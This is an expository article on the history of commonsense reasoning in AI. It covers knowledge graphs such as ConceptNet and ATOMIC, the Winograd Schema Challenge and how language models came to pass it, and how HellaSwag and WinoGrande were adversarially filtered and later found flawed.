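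Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, give another reason for doubt. They analysed three of the elaborate networks that researchers had built to reason over ConceptNet, including KagNet, and found that they could remove the information about which concepts the entries connected without losing accuracy. They then built a replacement that does little more than count entries by type. It outperformed them all with about 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 2.8 million in one of the originals. It also did best on a second test, about elementary science, so the way people built CommonsenseQA doesn't fully explain the result. The elaborate networks' use of the graph probably wasn't much like reasoning.

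### Choi's case for language

Yejin Choi, who led much of the work on ATOMIC and COMET, explained the thinking behind it in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (Choi, 2022). She recalls that until a few years earlier, researchers who wanted to be taken seriously avoided the word "commonsense". She blames logic for much of the earlier failure.

One of its arguments is that people draw conclusions that are plausible but not certain. In a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard, one monster runs behind another in a tunnel. Viewers see a hostile pursuer and a frightened victim, although the two faces are identical. They would change their minds if they learned that the monsters were practising a dance. A system that accepts only conclusions that must be true could conclude very little from the picture.

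This is a good argument against strict deduction, but a weaker one against Cyc, which weighed arguments for and against its default conclusions. Choi's argument about scope also applies to Cyc. People keep combining old concepts into new ones, so no fixed set of symbols can cover them all. Formal systems also depend on an "oracle" to supply the symbols and rules, and nobody knew how to produce enough of them automatically. Adding probabilities doesn't help, because somebody still has to supply the rules they apply to. Language already covers whatever people can describe, and using it lets a system draw on everything a model learned in pretraining.

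Choi also points out that people looking at the monsters never consider that the monsters might be swimming. The likely explanation comes to mind without their searching through the unlikely ones. Language models similarly produce a sentence word by word without listing the alternative sentences. This bears on Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus's worry about finding the relevant facts, since COMET answers without searching a list of facts. Given a description of a man who stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches, COMET wrote that he wants to start a fire, although ATOMIC had no entry about stacking kindling.

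Choi did not think that language models alone would be enough. In the essay, Choi credits COMET's success to the combination of neural network and graph, and says its ability to generalise would otherwise have been "unattainable". The evidence that this combination was necessary was already doubtful, given that GPT-3 could write a better graph than people had. Choi made a similar point about ethics. Delphi, a model fine-tuned on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, gave answers that people approved 80 to 92% of the time, against 52.3% for GPT-3 without this fine-tuning. Choi took this to suggest that scale alone does not give models human values. But GPT-3's low score may partly reflect a failure to draw out what the model had learned, as seems to have happened with ATOMIC. The score also measures only whether a model can predict moral judgements, not whether it would act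 on them.

The essay described common sense as far from solved. A year later, in *Common Sense*, Choi (2023) granted that larger models seemed to be winning on the leaderboards, but argued that smaller models could have an advantage if researchers gave them knowledge and better reasoning procedures.

### What the weights leave out

COMET did absorb the knowledge graphs, since its developers trained it on them. Large language models in general came closer to bypassing the graphs, because they got most of their common sense from ordinary life as people describe it, which was also the volunteers' source. Saying that these models absorbed the graphs, as people sometimes do, is therefore misleading.

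It is also misleading about what a graph is for. *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021) notes that COMET, unlike other knowledge bases, holds its knowledge implicitly in its parameters. If asked what has to happen before someone drinks coffee, COMET can answer that someone pours it, but there is no entry to look up. A graph has entries that people can read and object to. While assembling ATOMIC 2020, Hwang and colleagues had workers go through some of the ConceptNet relations and remove prejudiced descriptions of people.

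Mistakes are also easier to correct. Xu and colleagues point out that developers can change how their system behaves by adding or deleting entries, without retraining. When ConceptNet takes a term from another database, it links to the original so users can check where the term came from. Pretraining doesn't record the source of each fact a model learns.

These advantages have limits. A link shows where an entry came from, which is much less than Cyc's step-by-step argument for a conclusion. Nobody reads millions of entries one by one. Editing a graph matters only if the model attached to it uses what the entries say, and Wang and colleagues' counter gives some reason to doubt that such models do.

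Still, some jobs call for a fixed list that anyone can check. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) uses ConceptNet to find what a thing is made of and what parts and properties it has. The paper rejects asking a language model instead, partly because the answers would not be reproducible. *Building Trustworthy AI* (2025) argues for explicit knowledge, also for the sake of reliability. Graphs have remained useful for making tests too. ConceptNet supplied the questions for CommonsenseQA, and ATOMIC supplied those for Social IQa, which tests common sense about people. West and colleagues valued the graph format because when a language model writes out what it has learned as separate entries, people can read and judge them and throw out the bad ones before anyone trains another model on the rest.

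## The Winograd Schema Challenge

People wrote CommonsenseQA's questions from a knowledge graph, and a program with access to the graph could sometimes exploit that. In 2010, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had proposed a test that was supposed to rule out such shortcuts. Each question is about an ambiguous pronoun, an idea Levesque took from a sentence in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence."

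In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated," readers take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be using something else, presumably what they know about why councils refuse permits.

### Twin sentences

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) sets out the rules. Its best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" is the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", "it" is the suitcase.

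The two sentences may differ only in a word or two, such as "big" and "small". Both must mention two people, things or groups that the pronoun could grammatically refer to, and the one it naturally refers to must change from one sentence to the other. It must not be possible to find the answer just by knowing what sort of thing a word can describe. Levesque and colleagues therefore excluded a pair in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant in one sentence and carcinogenic in the other, since pills can't be pregnant. The sentence about the horse's wet head that Cyc's staff worked from would fail too, because barns don't have heads.

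A program also must not be able to solve a schema just by knowing which words tend to occur together. Levesque and colleagues called schemas that meet this condition "Google-proof". In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", a program can pick the racecar because people often write about fast racecars, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. Finally, people should find both sentences in a schema easy, ideally so easy that they don't notice the ambiguity.

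The organisers pick one sentence from each pair at random and show the contestant only that one. A program that always chooses whichever thing the sentence mentions last will be right about the small suitcase and wrong about the big trophy, so over many pairs it will average 50%, the same as guessing. So will a program that relies on any other clue that is the same in both sentences, such as the fact that people write about suitcases more often than trophies.

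The twin design does not protect against clues that come from the special word itself. A program that links "fast" with racecars and "slow" with school buses gets both sentences right. So the authors had to catch such pairs by judgement and Google searches, and they missed some.

Schemas also turned out to be hard to write. As Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis wrote most of the early ones in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. Some promising ideas failed. In one, Tom's books are full of mistakes and some of "them" are worthless, so "them" means the books. Changing "worthless" to "foolish" was meant to make "them" refer to the mistakes, but "foolish mistake" is such a common phrase that it gives the answer away. The collection grew to 285 sentences, and researchers usually report scores on the first 273.

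### What a pass was supposed to show

Levesque and colleagues wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge in a typed conversation that it is human. They disliked that the test requires the machine to deceive someone and lets it joke or evade instead of answering. A Winograd schema has one right answer, and marking it takes no expertise.

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern considered two claims about what success would show. The stronger was that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense in which people think. They preferred not to defend this, and settled for the claim that it would be behaving in a way that we would call evidence of thinking in a person.

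They also believed that, to pass the test, a machine would need commonsense knowledge about space, time, physical objects, emotions and social life. They considered McCarthy's approach, which used explicit knowledge and procedures for reasoning with it, "the most likely path to success", and hoped the test would encourage research on it.

"The Winograd Schema Challenge" came close to claiming that a particular method was necessary, but did not go that far. It called the test "agnostic" about methods and said that if statistics over large collections of text worked better, "so be it". But it predicted that a large body of English text would probably not help much, and called it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" could switch the answer from one group to the other. Language models later tested this prediction.

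### Rules, logic and web searches

The only contest took place at an AI conference in 2016. Its qualifying round replaced schemas with 60 similar pronoun problems, mostly from books, because finding such problems is easier than writing schemas. In one from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own. "She" must be Mrs. March, since the baby already belongs to the mother. Unlike schemas, these problems have no nearly identical twin with a different answer, so sentence structure can sometimes reveal the answer.

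Six systems entered the contest. The best, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, got 58% right. That was too low for a prize under the rules, and NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the collection's home page, records that the contest never reached the second round. Most of the other systems used hand-coded knowledge that covered only the examples the organisers had already published, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

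A later logic-based program shows more clearly where this approach stopped making progress. *Using Answer Set Programming for Commonsense Reasoning in the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Sharma, 2019) works through the sentence "The man could not lift his son because he was so weak."

1. The program represents the sentence as a graph, with words as nodes and labelled links between them. Each node also has a class. "Man", "son" and "he" are all persons.
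2. It receives a piece of knowledge in the same form: if person1 cannot lift someone because person2 is weak, then person1 is the same as person2.
3. It looks for a way to lay the knowledge over the sentence so that the links agree and each pair of matched nodes has the same class. Here the man matches person1, the son matches "someone", and "he" matches person2.
4. Since person1 and person2 are the same, "he" is the man.

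*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) reports that the program solved 240 of 285 sentences, or 84.2%, when people prepared the graphs and supplied the knowledge. (Sharma gives the total as 291, so the score would be 82.5%.) When it relied on automatic parsing and a search engine, it solved 120, or 42%. It can score below 50% because it gives no answer when it finds no match.

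The higher score is weak evidence that the program had common sense, because whoever wrote the rule about person1 and person2 had practically answered the question already. The lower score reflects the difficulty, which Cyc's developers also had, of translating ordinary English into logical form and finding the one relevant fact.

In 2018 another rule-based system became the first to beat chance on the whole set, with 57.1%. It searched the web for sentences describing similar situations and used them as evidence for one candidate or the other. But the set has only 273 questions, and Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) warned in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* that a score above chance on so few could be "a lucky draw". If ten programs guess at random, the chance that at least one scores over 55% is more than one in three.

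### Choosing the likelier sentence

In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, two Google researchers, Trinh and Le (2018), used a language model instead of rules or searches. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and had the model compute which resulting sentence was more probable. For the trophy question, the model compared "because the trophy is too big" with "because the suitcase is too big".

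The probability of a string of words is the product of the probabilities that the model gives each word in turn. For a candidate c, the score is

Score(c) = P(is | …, c) × P(too | …, c, is) × P(big | …, c, is, too)

where the dots stand for "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because". The program computes the score for each candidate and chooses the higher. With invented numbers, the calculation for both twins might go like this:

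| Ending | After "the trophy" | After "the suitcase" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is too big" | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.0060 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0015 | trophy |
| "is too small" | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0006 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.0036 | suitcase |

The words "is" and "too" make no difference here, so the choice depends entirely on the last word. To choose correctly, the model must assign "big" a higher probability after one noun and "small" a higher probability after the other.

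The score leaves out the probability of the candidate itself because a rare word like "trophy" could lose just for being rare. If the model gave "trophy" a probability of 0.01 at that point in the sentence and "suitcase" 0.05, multiplying these in would change their scores from 0.0060 and 0.0015 to 0.00006 and 0.000075, and the program would wrongly choose the suitcase. Trinh and Le found that scoring only the words after the candidate corrected 64 of the 102 mistakes that one of their models made on the set when it scored whole sentences.

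A single model trained on ordinary text got 56.4%, and ten models together got 61.5%. Trinh and Le then chose nearly a million web documents that shared the most words and phrases with the test questions, though not the answers, and trained four more models on these. All fourteen together reached 63.7%. They also ranked the words in each question by how much they affected the answer. In 115 of 178 correctly answered questions, the special word was among the top two, which suggests that the models were often using the right part of the sentence.

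In October 2018, *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, a commentary on their paper, argued that data-driven approaches could not be serious models of the commonsense reasoning that language understanding needs. Thirteen months later, a language model scored 90% on the challenge, but high scores can't directly refute a claim about what counts as a serious model.

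### From chance to ninety per cent

| Year | Method | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Liu's approach from the contest: a neural network with word meanings learned partly from cause-and-effect pairs | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Rules plus web search | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le: fourteen language models, choosing the likelier sentence | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a larger general language model, used in the same way | 70.7% |
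| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun problems and on Wikipedia sentences with a repeated noun hidden | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, a much larger language model, with no fine-tuning | 88.3% |

WinoGrande is a collection of about 44,000 problems that online workers wrote to resemble Winograd schemas. Training on it accounts for much of the jump in late 2019. But GPT-3 came within two points of RoBERTa without training on any such collection, so a large enough model did not need the special training.

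People scored 92.1% in a study that used 143 of the schemas. Another study reported 86.5% on the whole set, but only in a footnote that didn't describe the method, and Kocijan and colleagues consider the figure anomalously low. On similar collections, people have scored between 90% and 96%. RoBERTa and GPT-3 were therefore at or slightly below the human level, about three years after the best system in the contest had barely done better than random guessing.

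The original paper claimed that clever tricks with word order or other features of words would not work. In a 2020 review, Kocijan and four colleagues wrote that this claim "has been falsified", at least for the sentences published with it. Two of the five reviewers, Davis and Morgenstern, had made the claim themselves.

### How much of the score was common sense?

Some of the questions were not Google-proof, meaning that word association alone could answer them. Trichelair and colleagues had people look for such questions and found 37, or 13.6% of the set. In one, a tree falls in a storm and crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Word association is enough to pick the roof, because people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees.

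These questions raised the early language models' scores. Trinh and Le's fourteen models got 83.8% of them right but only 60.6% of the others. A mid-sized version of GPT-2 got 91.9% and 65.7%. Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two candidates in 131 sentences where this made sense, as in "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie". The swap changes the correct answer, so a program that understands the sentence should always change its answer too. The fourteen models did so only 44% of the time.

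This is good evidence that the 2018 scores had little to do with common sense. It matters much less for later scores, because even if RoBERTa got all 37 easy questions right, it would have needed about 89% on the rest to reach 90.1% overall.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, criticised the apparent progress more broadly, attributing it to lax scoring, artefacts (accidental clues in the wording), and knowledge that models gain when developers train them on thousands of similar problems.

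A stricter scoring rule gives a model a point only if it gets both sentences in a pair right. Under this rule, the score of a retrained version of RoBERTa fell from 89.7% to 79.4%, which is still high, since guessing earns 25%. These figures imply that the model got both sentences right in 108 of the 136 pairs and exactly one right in the other 28. In those 28 pairs it gave the same answer to both sentences, so it must have failed to account for the special word, which is a real weakness. But a model that used only clues common to both sentences would have got no pairs right.

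Elazar and colleagues looked for artefacts by removing parts of the questions. With both candidates deleted, the trophy sentence becomes roughly "doesn't fit into because it is too large", though the model is still given the two nouns as possible answers. They reasoned that nobody could properly solve such fragments, yet their model got both twins right in 40.4% of the pairs, and in 33.9% when given only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun. It also solved the shortened trophy pair, possibly from memory, since hundreds of articles quote that example. The set therefore contains more clues than intended, but far too few to account for 79.4%.

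The complaint about leakage is that training problems can teach a model the facts it is then tested on. If a ball crashes through a table and one of them is made of steel, it is probably the ball. WinoGrande's training problems include one in which a steel property is harder than a wooden one, and a model could learn the fact it needs from that problem. Elazar and colleagues argued that there are far too many commonsense facts to teach this way, so a fair test should measure what a model knows from pretraining alone.

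They therefore tested six models with no training on the task. They put the correct noun in place of the pronoun, hid the special word, and checked whether the model found "large" or "small" more probable. On WinoGrande, none of the six got both twins right more often than chance, and the best score was 20.8%. They concluded that the models perform randomly, and that their common sense came mostly from fine-tuning.

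On the original schemas, though, the best of these models got both twins right in 57.6% of the pairs without fine-tuning, and in 54.8% once the word-association questions were removed. Elazar and colleagues discounted this result because of the artefacts. But on the remaining questions, a fine-tuned model got only 34.4% when the candidates were deleted from the sentences, so artefacts are unlikely to explain all of the 54.8%. Elazar and colleagues also suggested that WinoGrande's less natural sentences might be part of the reason models did badly on it before fine-tuning. One model improved suddenly after about 500 training examples, and the team acknowledged that it may already have had some of the knowledge. In that case, its earlier mistakes were partly elicitation failures, as COMET's training had suggested for GPT-2.

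GPT-3 was not fine-tuned, so the argument about leakage from fine-tuning doesn't apply to it. Elazar and colleagues called its results "rather impressive", but pointed out that some of the test questions were in its training text, as OpenAI had reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). An automatic check flagged 45% of the questions, and OpenAI's researchers then found 132 schemas in the training data, though in a different format from the test. On the questions with no overlap, the score was 2.6% lower, at about 86%. GPT-3 also got 77.7% on WinoGrande, the collection in which Elazar and colleagues had found fewer artefacts. Memorised questions and artefacts probably helped it a little, but most of its score must have come from what it had learned from other text.

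### Hofstadter's warning

Several people had warned the creators that a program might pass without understanding anything. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this point most forcefully in an email to Davis on 5 February 2011, years before any program came close. He liked Winograd's sentence but considered it one type of example among thousands. He predicted that engineers would develop "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one narrow task, and that nobody would work on the much larger problem of what it is to understand language. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with the right resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student at Oxford when he led the work behind the 72.5% score years later.

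Kocijan and colleagues think Hofstadter was right. He was certainly right that success on pronouns would not show whether a machine understands, and researchers did tailor their methods to the test. Trinh and Le chose training text that resembled the questions, and others fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on thousands of pronoun problems.

He was less right about where the solution would come from. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text in general, not to resolve pronouns, and the model could then translate, answer questions and do many other things. "Brute force" fairly describes the amount of computation involved, but GPT-3 was not a trick for a single type of sentence.

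### What the creators concluded

Kocijan and colleagues drew four lessons from the defeat, one of which is that people who propose a proxy test rarely give a solid argument connecting it to the ability they care about. The original argument for the challenge was that a machine that could resolve the pronouns must have common sense, and that a machine with common sense could act intelligently. Kocijan and colleagues now think both steps were wrong. The idea of an AI-complete problem had encouraged this reasoning by suggesting that a small task could require every other part of intelligence.

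They also regret that the test covered so little of common sense. Schemas were so hard to write that their writers took whatever worked instead of covering the subject systematically. Only one schema deals with what someone believes about another person's beliefs. None deals with ethics, and hardly any deal with farming or crafts such as knitting. This criticism is fair, although they concede that language models could probably solve schemas on these subjects too.

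Another lesson is that making a test easy to grade can weaken it. In 2013 several researchers suggested that programs should also have to explain their answers, but the creators saw no clear way to grade explanations and decided against it. Later studies found that models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the correct reason. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that leaving out explanations hastened the challenge's defeat, but admit that if the challenge had required them, they would probably now be writing about how hard explanations are to grade.

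The remaining lesson, which matters most for judging claims that a problem is fundamentally hard, is that the way people do a task may not be the only way to do it. The challenge's creators looked at how people resolve these pronouns and concluded that a machine would have to do the same, which Kocijan and colleagues now call a mistake. In one schema, Bob pays for Charlie's college education and Charlie acts as though it never happened. The task is to decide who "he" is in "He is very hurt" or "He is very ungrateful." A person can tell because they know that paying for someone's education is generous and that people expect gratitude for it. It seemed obvious that a machine would need this knowledge and some way to reason with it.

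In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern believed that passing the test would take commonsense knowledge and that statistics from text would not be enough. Language models later passed, so at least one of these beliefs was wrong. Kocijan and colleagues abandoned both, but they may not have needed to. One could equally well keep the first and say that the models passed because they had learned a fair amount of common sense from text. The lesson about methods even supports this reading, since a machine that doesn't reason as people do may still have the knowledge in some other form.

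Pronoun scores can't distinguish between these readings, because a model would pass under either. Stronger evidence would come from whether the same models also do well on other tasks that require the same knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues thought they did not. They pointed out that a large object won't fit in a small container whether one is reading a sentence, watching a video or loading a van, and they saw little evidence that models could use this fact reliably outside the pronoun task.

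This is the right kind of evidence, but it is now old. Their sceptical verdict dates from January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of the failures they cite are from GPT-3 and earlier systems. Models in 2026 still miss some easy questions, but those mistakes need to be examined separately.

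## HellaSwag and WinoGrande: tests filtered to defeat language models

When language models first did well on tests of common sense, some researchers suspected that the models were exploiting accidental clues, which even the experts who wrote the Winograd schemas had not entirely avoided. So researchers started using language models to find the clues and threw out whatever was too easy for a model, a method they call adversarial filtering.

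### How BERT beat SWAG

The first test of this kind, *SWAG* (2018), presented a caption from a video and four possible next events. One was the real next caption, and a language model had written the other three. The best model at launch scored 59.2%, while five online workers voting together scored 88%. Later that year, BERT scored above 86%.

Rowan Zellers, who had led the work on SWAG, then tried to find out how BERT answered the test's questions. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) retrained BERT on altered versions of the questions. When BERT saw only the four endings and not the caption before them, it still scored 74.8%, compared with 86.7% on the full questions. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than ten points. With both changes, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions. BERT had apparently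 learned, in large part, to tell human-written endings from machine-written ones.

The main problem was the weak language model that had written the wrong endings. When Zellers and colleagues filtered that model's endings against BERT, they could not get BERT's score below about 75%. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, BERT's score fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

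### Replacing the easy endings

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT-Large to try to recognise them. The openings came from video captions and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

1. The generator writes far more wrong endings than the test needs.
2. A program splits the questions at random and trains BERT on 80% of them to pick out the real ending.
3. BERT answers the other 20%. Where it easily recognises an ending as machine-written, the program swaps in another one.
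4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, with a new split and a fresh copy of BERT, until BERT's accuracy stops falling.
5. Online workers read the results, and the program replaces any machine-written ending they find realistic.

One question is about a woman with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the real ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that BERT gives this ending a probability of 0.70 and the three wrong ones 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01. The program keeps the wrong ending with probability 0.25 and replaces the other two. In the next round, BERT might give 0.35 to the real ending and 0.40 to one of the replacements, getting the question wrong.

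Step 5 is necessary because an ending that fools BERT may be a good ending. Before workers checked the video questions, BERT scored 25.5% on them, but people scored only 60%. Several rounds of checking raised the human score to 94%.

The finished test has 70,000 questions. BERT-Large scored 47.3% at launch and people scored 95.6%. The best model from SWAG's launch scored 33.3%, so the questions were also hard for models other than the one used to filter them.

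### AFLite: deleting the easy questions

In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) asked whether scores of around 90% on Winograd schemas came from common sense or from unintended clues in the questions. They had online workers write 77,000 questions in twin pairs. Each question had a blank and two options for filling it. To keep the topics varied, each worker had to use a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. Other workers then checked the questions, and about 53,000 passed.

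Since people had written these questions, there was no pool of spare endings to draw on. The researchers' algorithm, AFLite, only deletes. It also avoids retraining a large model in every round. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa once, using 6,000 questions that they then discarded, and had it convert each remaining question into a list of numbers, x. This list is the model's internal representation of the question. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the first option if

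w · x + b > 0

and the second option otherwise. Such a simple rule can't do much reasoning, so if it finds the answer, RoBERTa's representation must already have made the answer easy to read off.

In each round, AFLite trains 64 linear classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, and each classifier answers the questions outside its own set. A question's score is the share of the classifiers' answers to it that are right. AFLite deletes the highest-scoring questions, up to 500 per round, but only those that score at least 0.75. It stops when a round deletes fewer than 500 questions or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

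With 47,000 questions at the start, each one gets about 50 answers in the first round. Here is how a round might treat six of them, with invented counts and a limit of three deletions instead of 500:

| Question | Right answers out of 50 | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first sentence | 48 | 0.96 | deleted |
| Pair 1, second sentence | 44 | 0.88 | deleted |
| Pair 2, first sentence | 41 | 0.82 | deleted |
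| Pair 2, second sentence | 33 | 0.66 | stays |
| Pair 3, first sentence | 39 | 0.78 | stays, because the round has reached its limit |
| Pair 3, second sentence | 24 | 0.48 | stays |

The next round trains new classifiers without the deleted questions. If the first sentence of pair 3 was easy only because it shared a pattern with those questions, its score will probably drop.

AFLite flagged a pair of sentences in which a monkey loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A program can solve both by matching "exciting" with the balls he loved and "dull" with the blocks he ignored. AFLite kept a pair in which Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more time in the other.

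But AFLite can't distinguish an accidental clue from real knowledge. It is arguably common sense that a monkey plays with what it finds exciting, and if RoBERTa's representation reflects this, AFLite will delete the question for that reason. A low score on a filtered test therefore partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions, just as a student would do badly on an exam made up of questions that similar students had got wrong.

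Filtering left 12,282 questions, of which 1,767 form the test set. Sakaguchi and colleagues put most of the deleted questions back as extra training data, bringing the total to about 44,000. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on all the available data, compared with 94.0% for people. When trained on the filtered questions alone, it scored no better than chance.

### How long the tests lasted

Both teams estimated what a model would need to match people. Sakaguchi and colleagues extended RoBERTa's learning curve and estimated more than 118,000 training questions, about three times as many as they had. Zellers and colleagues extended a plot of scores against computation and estimated a billion hours on a fast graphics chip of the time, unless algorithms or hardware improved. That is over 100,000 years on one chip, but developers can run many at once, and 50,000 would finish in a little over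 two years.

Like the ATOMIC team, Zellers and colleagues doubted that text contained enough common sense. A model might need an exponential number of examples to learn, for instance, that two seconds is too short a stop at a red light, unless it could reason more deeply. They thought people answer the questions by picturing the situation, not by working with the words.

RoBERTa reached 85.2% on HellaSwag two months after the paper came out, according to the public leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues kept. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reported 93.9% for a model trained on several commonsense tests together. A Google model with 269 billion parameters, described in *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022), set the record on WinoGrande. Most of the later WinoGrande scores below come from HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande*, a table of published results.

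| Date | Model | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, at launch | BERT-Large (HellaSwag), RoBERTa (WinoGrande) | 47.3% | 79.1% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% | |
| March 2021 | UNICORN, fine-tuned | 93.9% | 91.3% |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE-32B, fine-tuned | | 96.1% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, a few examples in the prompt | 95.3% | 87.5% |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, five examples in the prompt | | 88.5% |
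| | People | 95.6% | 94.0% |

Model scores on WinoGrande rose from 79.1% to 91.3% in about two years, and a model passed the human score a year later. That model had trained on WinoGrande's training questions, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were given only a few examples, remained about six points below people. On HellaSwag, GPT-4 came within 0.3 points of the human score. It scored higher than people on the WikiHow questions (98.0% to 96.5%) and lower on the video captions (90.1% to 94.0%).

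These scores are old for such a fast-moving field. The HellaSwag leaderboard closed in November 2024. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Winogrande*, a page that tracks results, still ranked GPT-4 first among 21 models. At least one model from the three years since GPT-4 would very likely score higher, so developers have probably stopped reporting results on the test.

GPT-4's score counts against the argument that text contains too little information only if the questions are sound. Zellers and colleagues had allowed that future models might succeed by picking up accidental patterns.

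### Faults in the questions

Many of HellaSwag's questions are flawed. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review the 10,042 questions that most people use for testing. It judged 39.7% of the openings ungrammatical, including nearly all of those from video captions. In 21.1% of the questions it found another ending as good as the official answer, and in 4.1% it found no plausible ending at all. A model's judgements are only approximate, but one would expect such faults from the method, because a filter tends to keep endings marked wrong that are actually reasonable, and the human checkers evidently missed some. The faults are concentrated in the video questions, so they may explain part of GPT-4's shortfall there.

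Chizhov and colleagues then repeated the experiment that had exposed the flaw in SWAG. When they gave models the endings without the opening, on average 68% of the answers were the same as with it. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chose the official answer to about 62% of the questions without the opening and 84% with it. Even where Claude had found no plausible ending, Qwen chose the official one 70% of the time. Exposure to the answers in training can't fully explain these results, because many of the unchanged answers were wrong.

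So newer models can again use the clue that HellaSwag was supposed to remove. BERT often couldn't tell the endings GPT wrote in 2019 from real ones, but newer models can probably reject many of them as bad writing. Epoch AI's *HellaSwag*, a short description of the test, still says it resists the shallow shortcuts "that earlier models exploited". That may be true of those shortcuts, but newer models have others. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag doesn't measure commonsense reasoning accurately. This seems right for comparing models, but the 68% figure slightly overstates the problem. A model can reject a man eating on a ladder in the middle of a shaving video partly by using knowledge of the world, and the opening still added 22 points to Qwen's score.

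They also released GoldenSwag, a set of 1,525 questions that passed their checks for grammar, ambiguity and differences in length. They dropped any question that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the opening. Small models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the larger ones scored higher. On balance, the bad questions had made HellaSwag understate the larger models' ability.

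WinoGrande has a different fault. AFLite filters each sentence separately, so it can delete one twin and keep the other, as with pair 2 in the example. About a third of the filtered questions have no twin, so they lack the protection that the twin design gave the original schemas.

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) found 82 of the 1,267 WinoGrande validation questions defective and paraphrased the rest so that the blank came last. A sentence ending "so _ had less time" might become "so the one with less time was _". All ten models in their main comparison did worse on the paraphrases. LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 78% to 70%, and the 7-billion version from 69% to 58%. The Pythia models' scores also fell, although their training text contained none of the questions, so memorisation explains little of the drop.

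Gevers and colleagues took the drop as a sign that WinoGrande overestimates models' reasoning, but they had also changed how they scored the answers. On the original questions they used Trinh and Le's method, which scores only the words after the blank. The reworded questions end with the blank, so the researchers scored the two options instead, which brings back the advantage of common words over rare ones. They acknowledge that the new scoring could explain the drop, though they consider it the better measure. Until someone tests the two changes separately, the result is weak evidence that rewording alone confuses the models.

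### Do the scores predict anything else?

A flawed test can still be useful if models that do well on it also do well elsewhere. Gevers and Daelemans checked this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026) with 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from six families and had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA (physical common sense) and Social IQa (common sense about people), and on a revised version of each test, including GoldenSwag and WinoWhat.

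The models then did eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. Three were about people's emotions, sarcasm and false beliefs, and three were about implied meaning, presupposition and indirect requests. The last two were TimeDial, about time in conversations, and TRIP, about whether the physical events in a story make sense. Tests of grammar, mathematics and science measured general ability.

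Gevers and Daelemans compared how the models ranked on each test. A rank correlation of 1 means the models come in the same order on two tests, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Across the eight tasks, the correlations for the four original tests averaged only 0.28 to 0.38. A model typically moved about six places in the ranking between a commonsense test and another task. The positive correlations were mostly with false beliefs (0.88 for WinoGrande) and TRIP, and to a lesser extent sarcasm. Several correlations with implied meaning were negative on one of the two measures.

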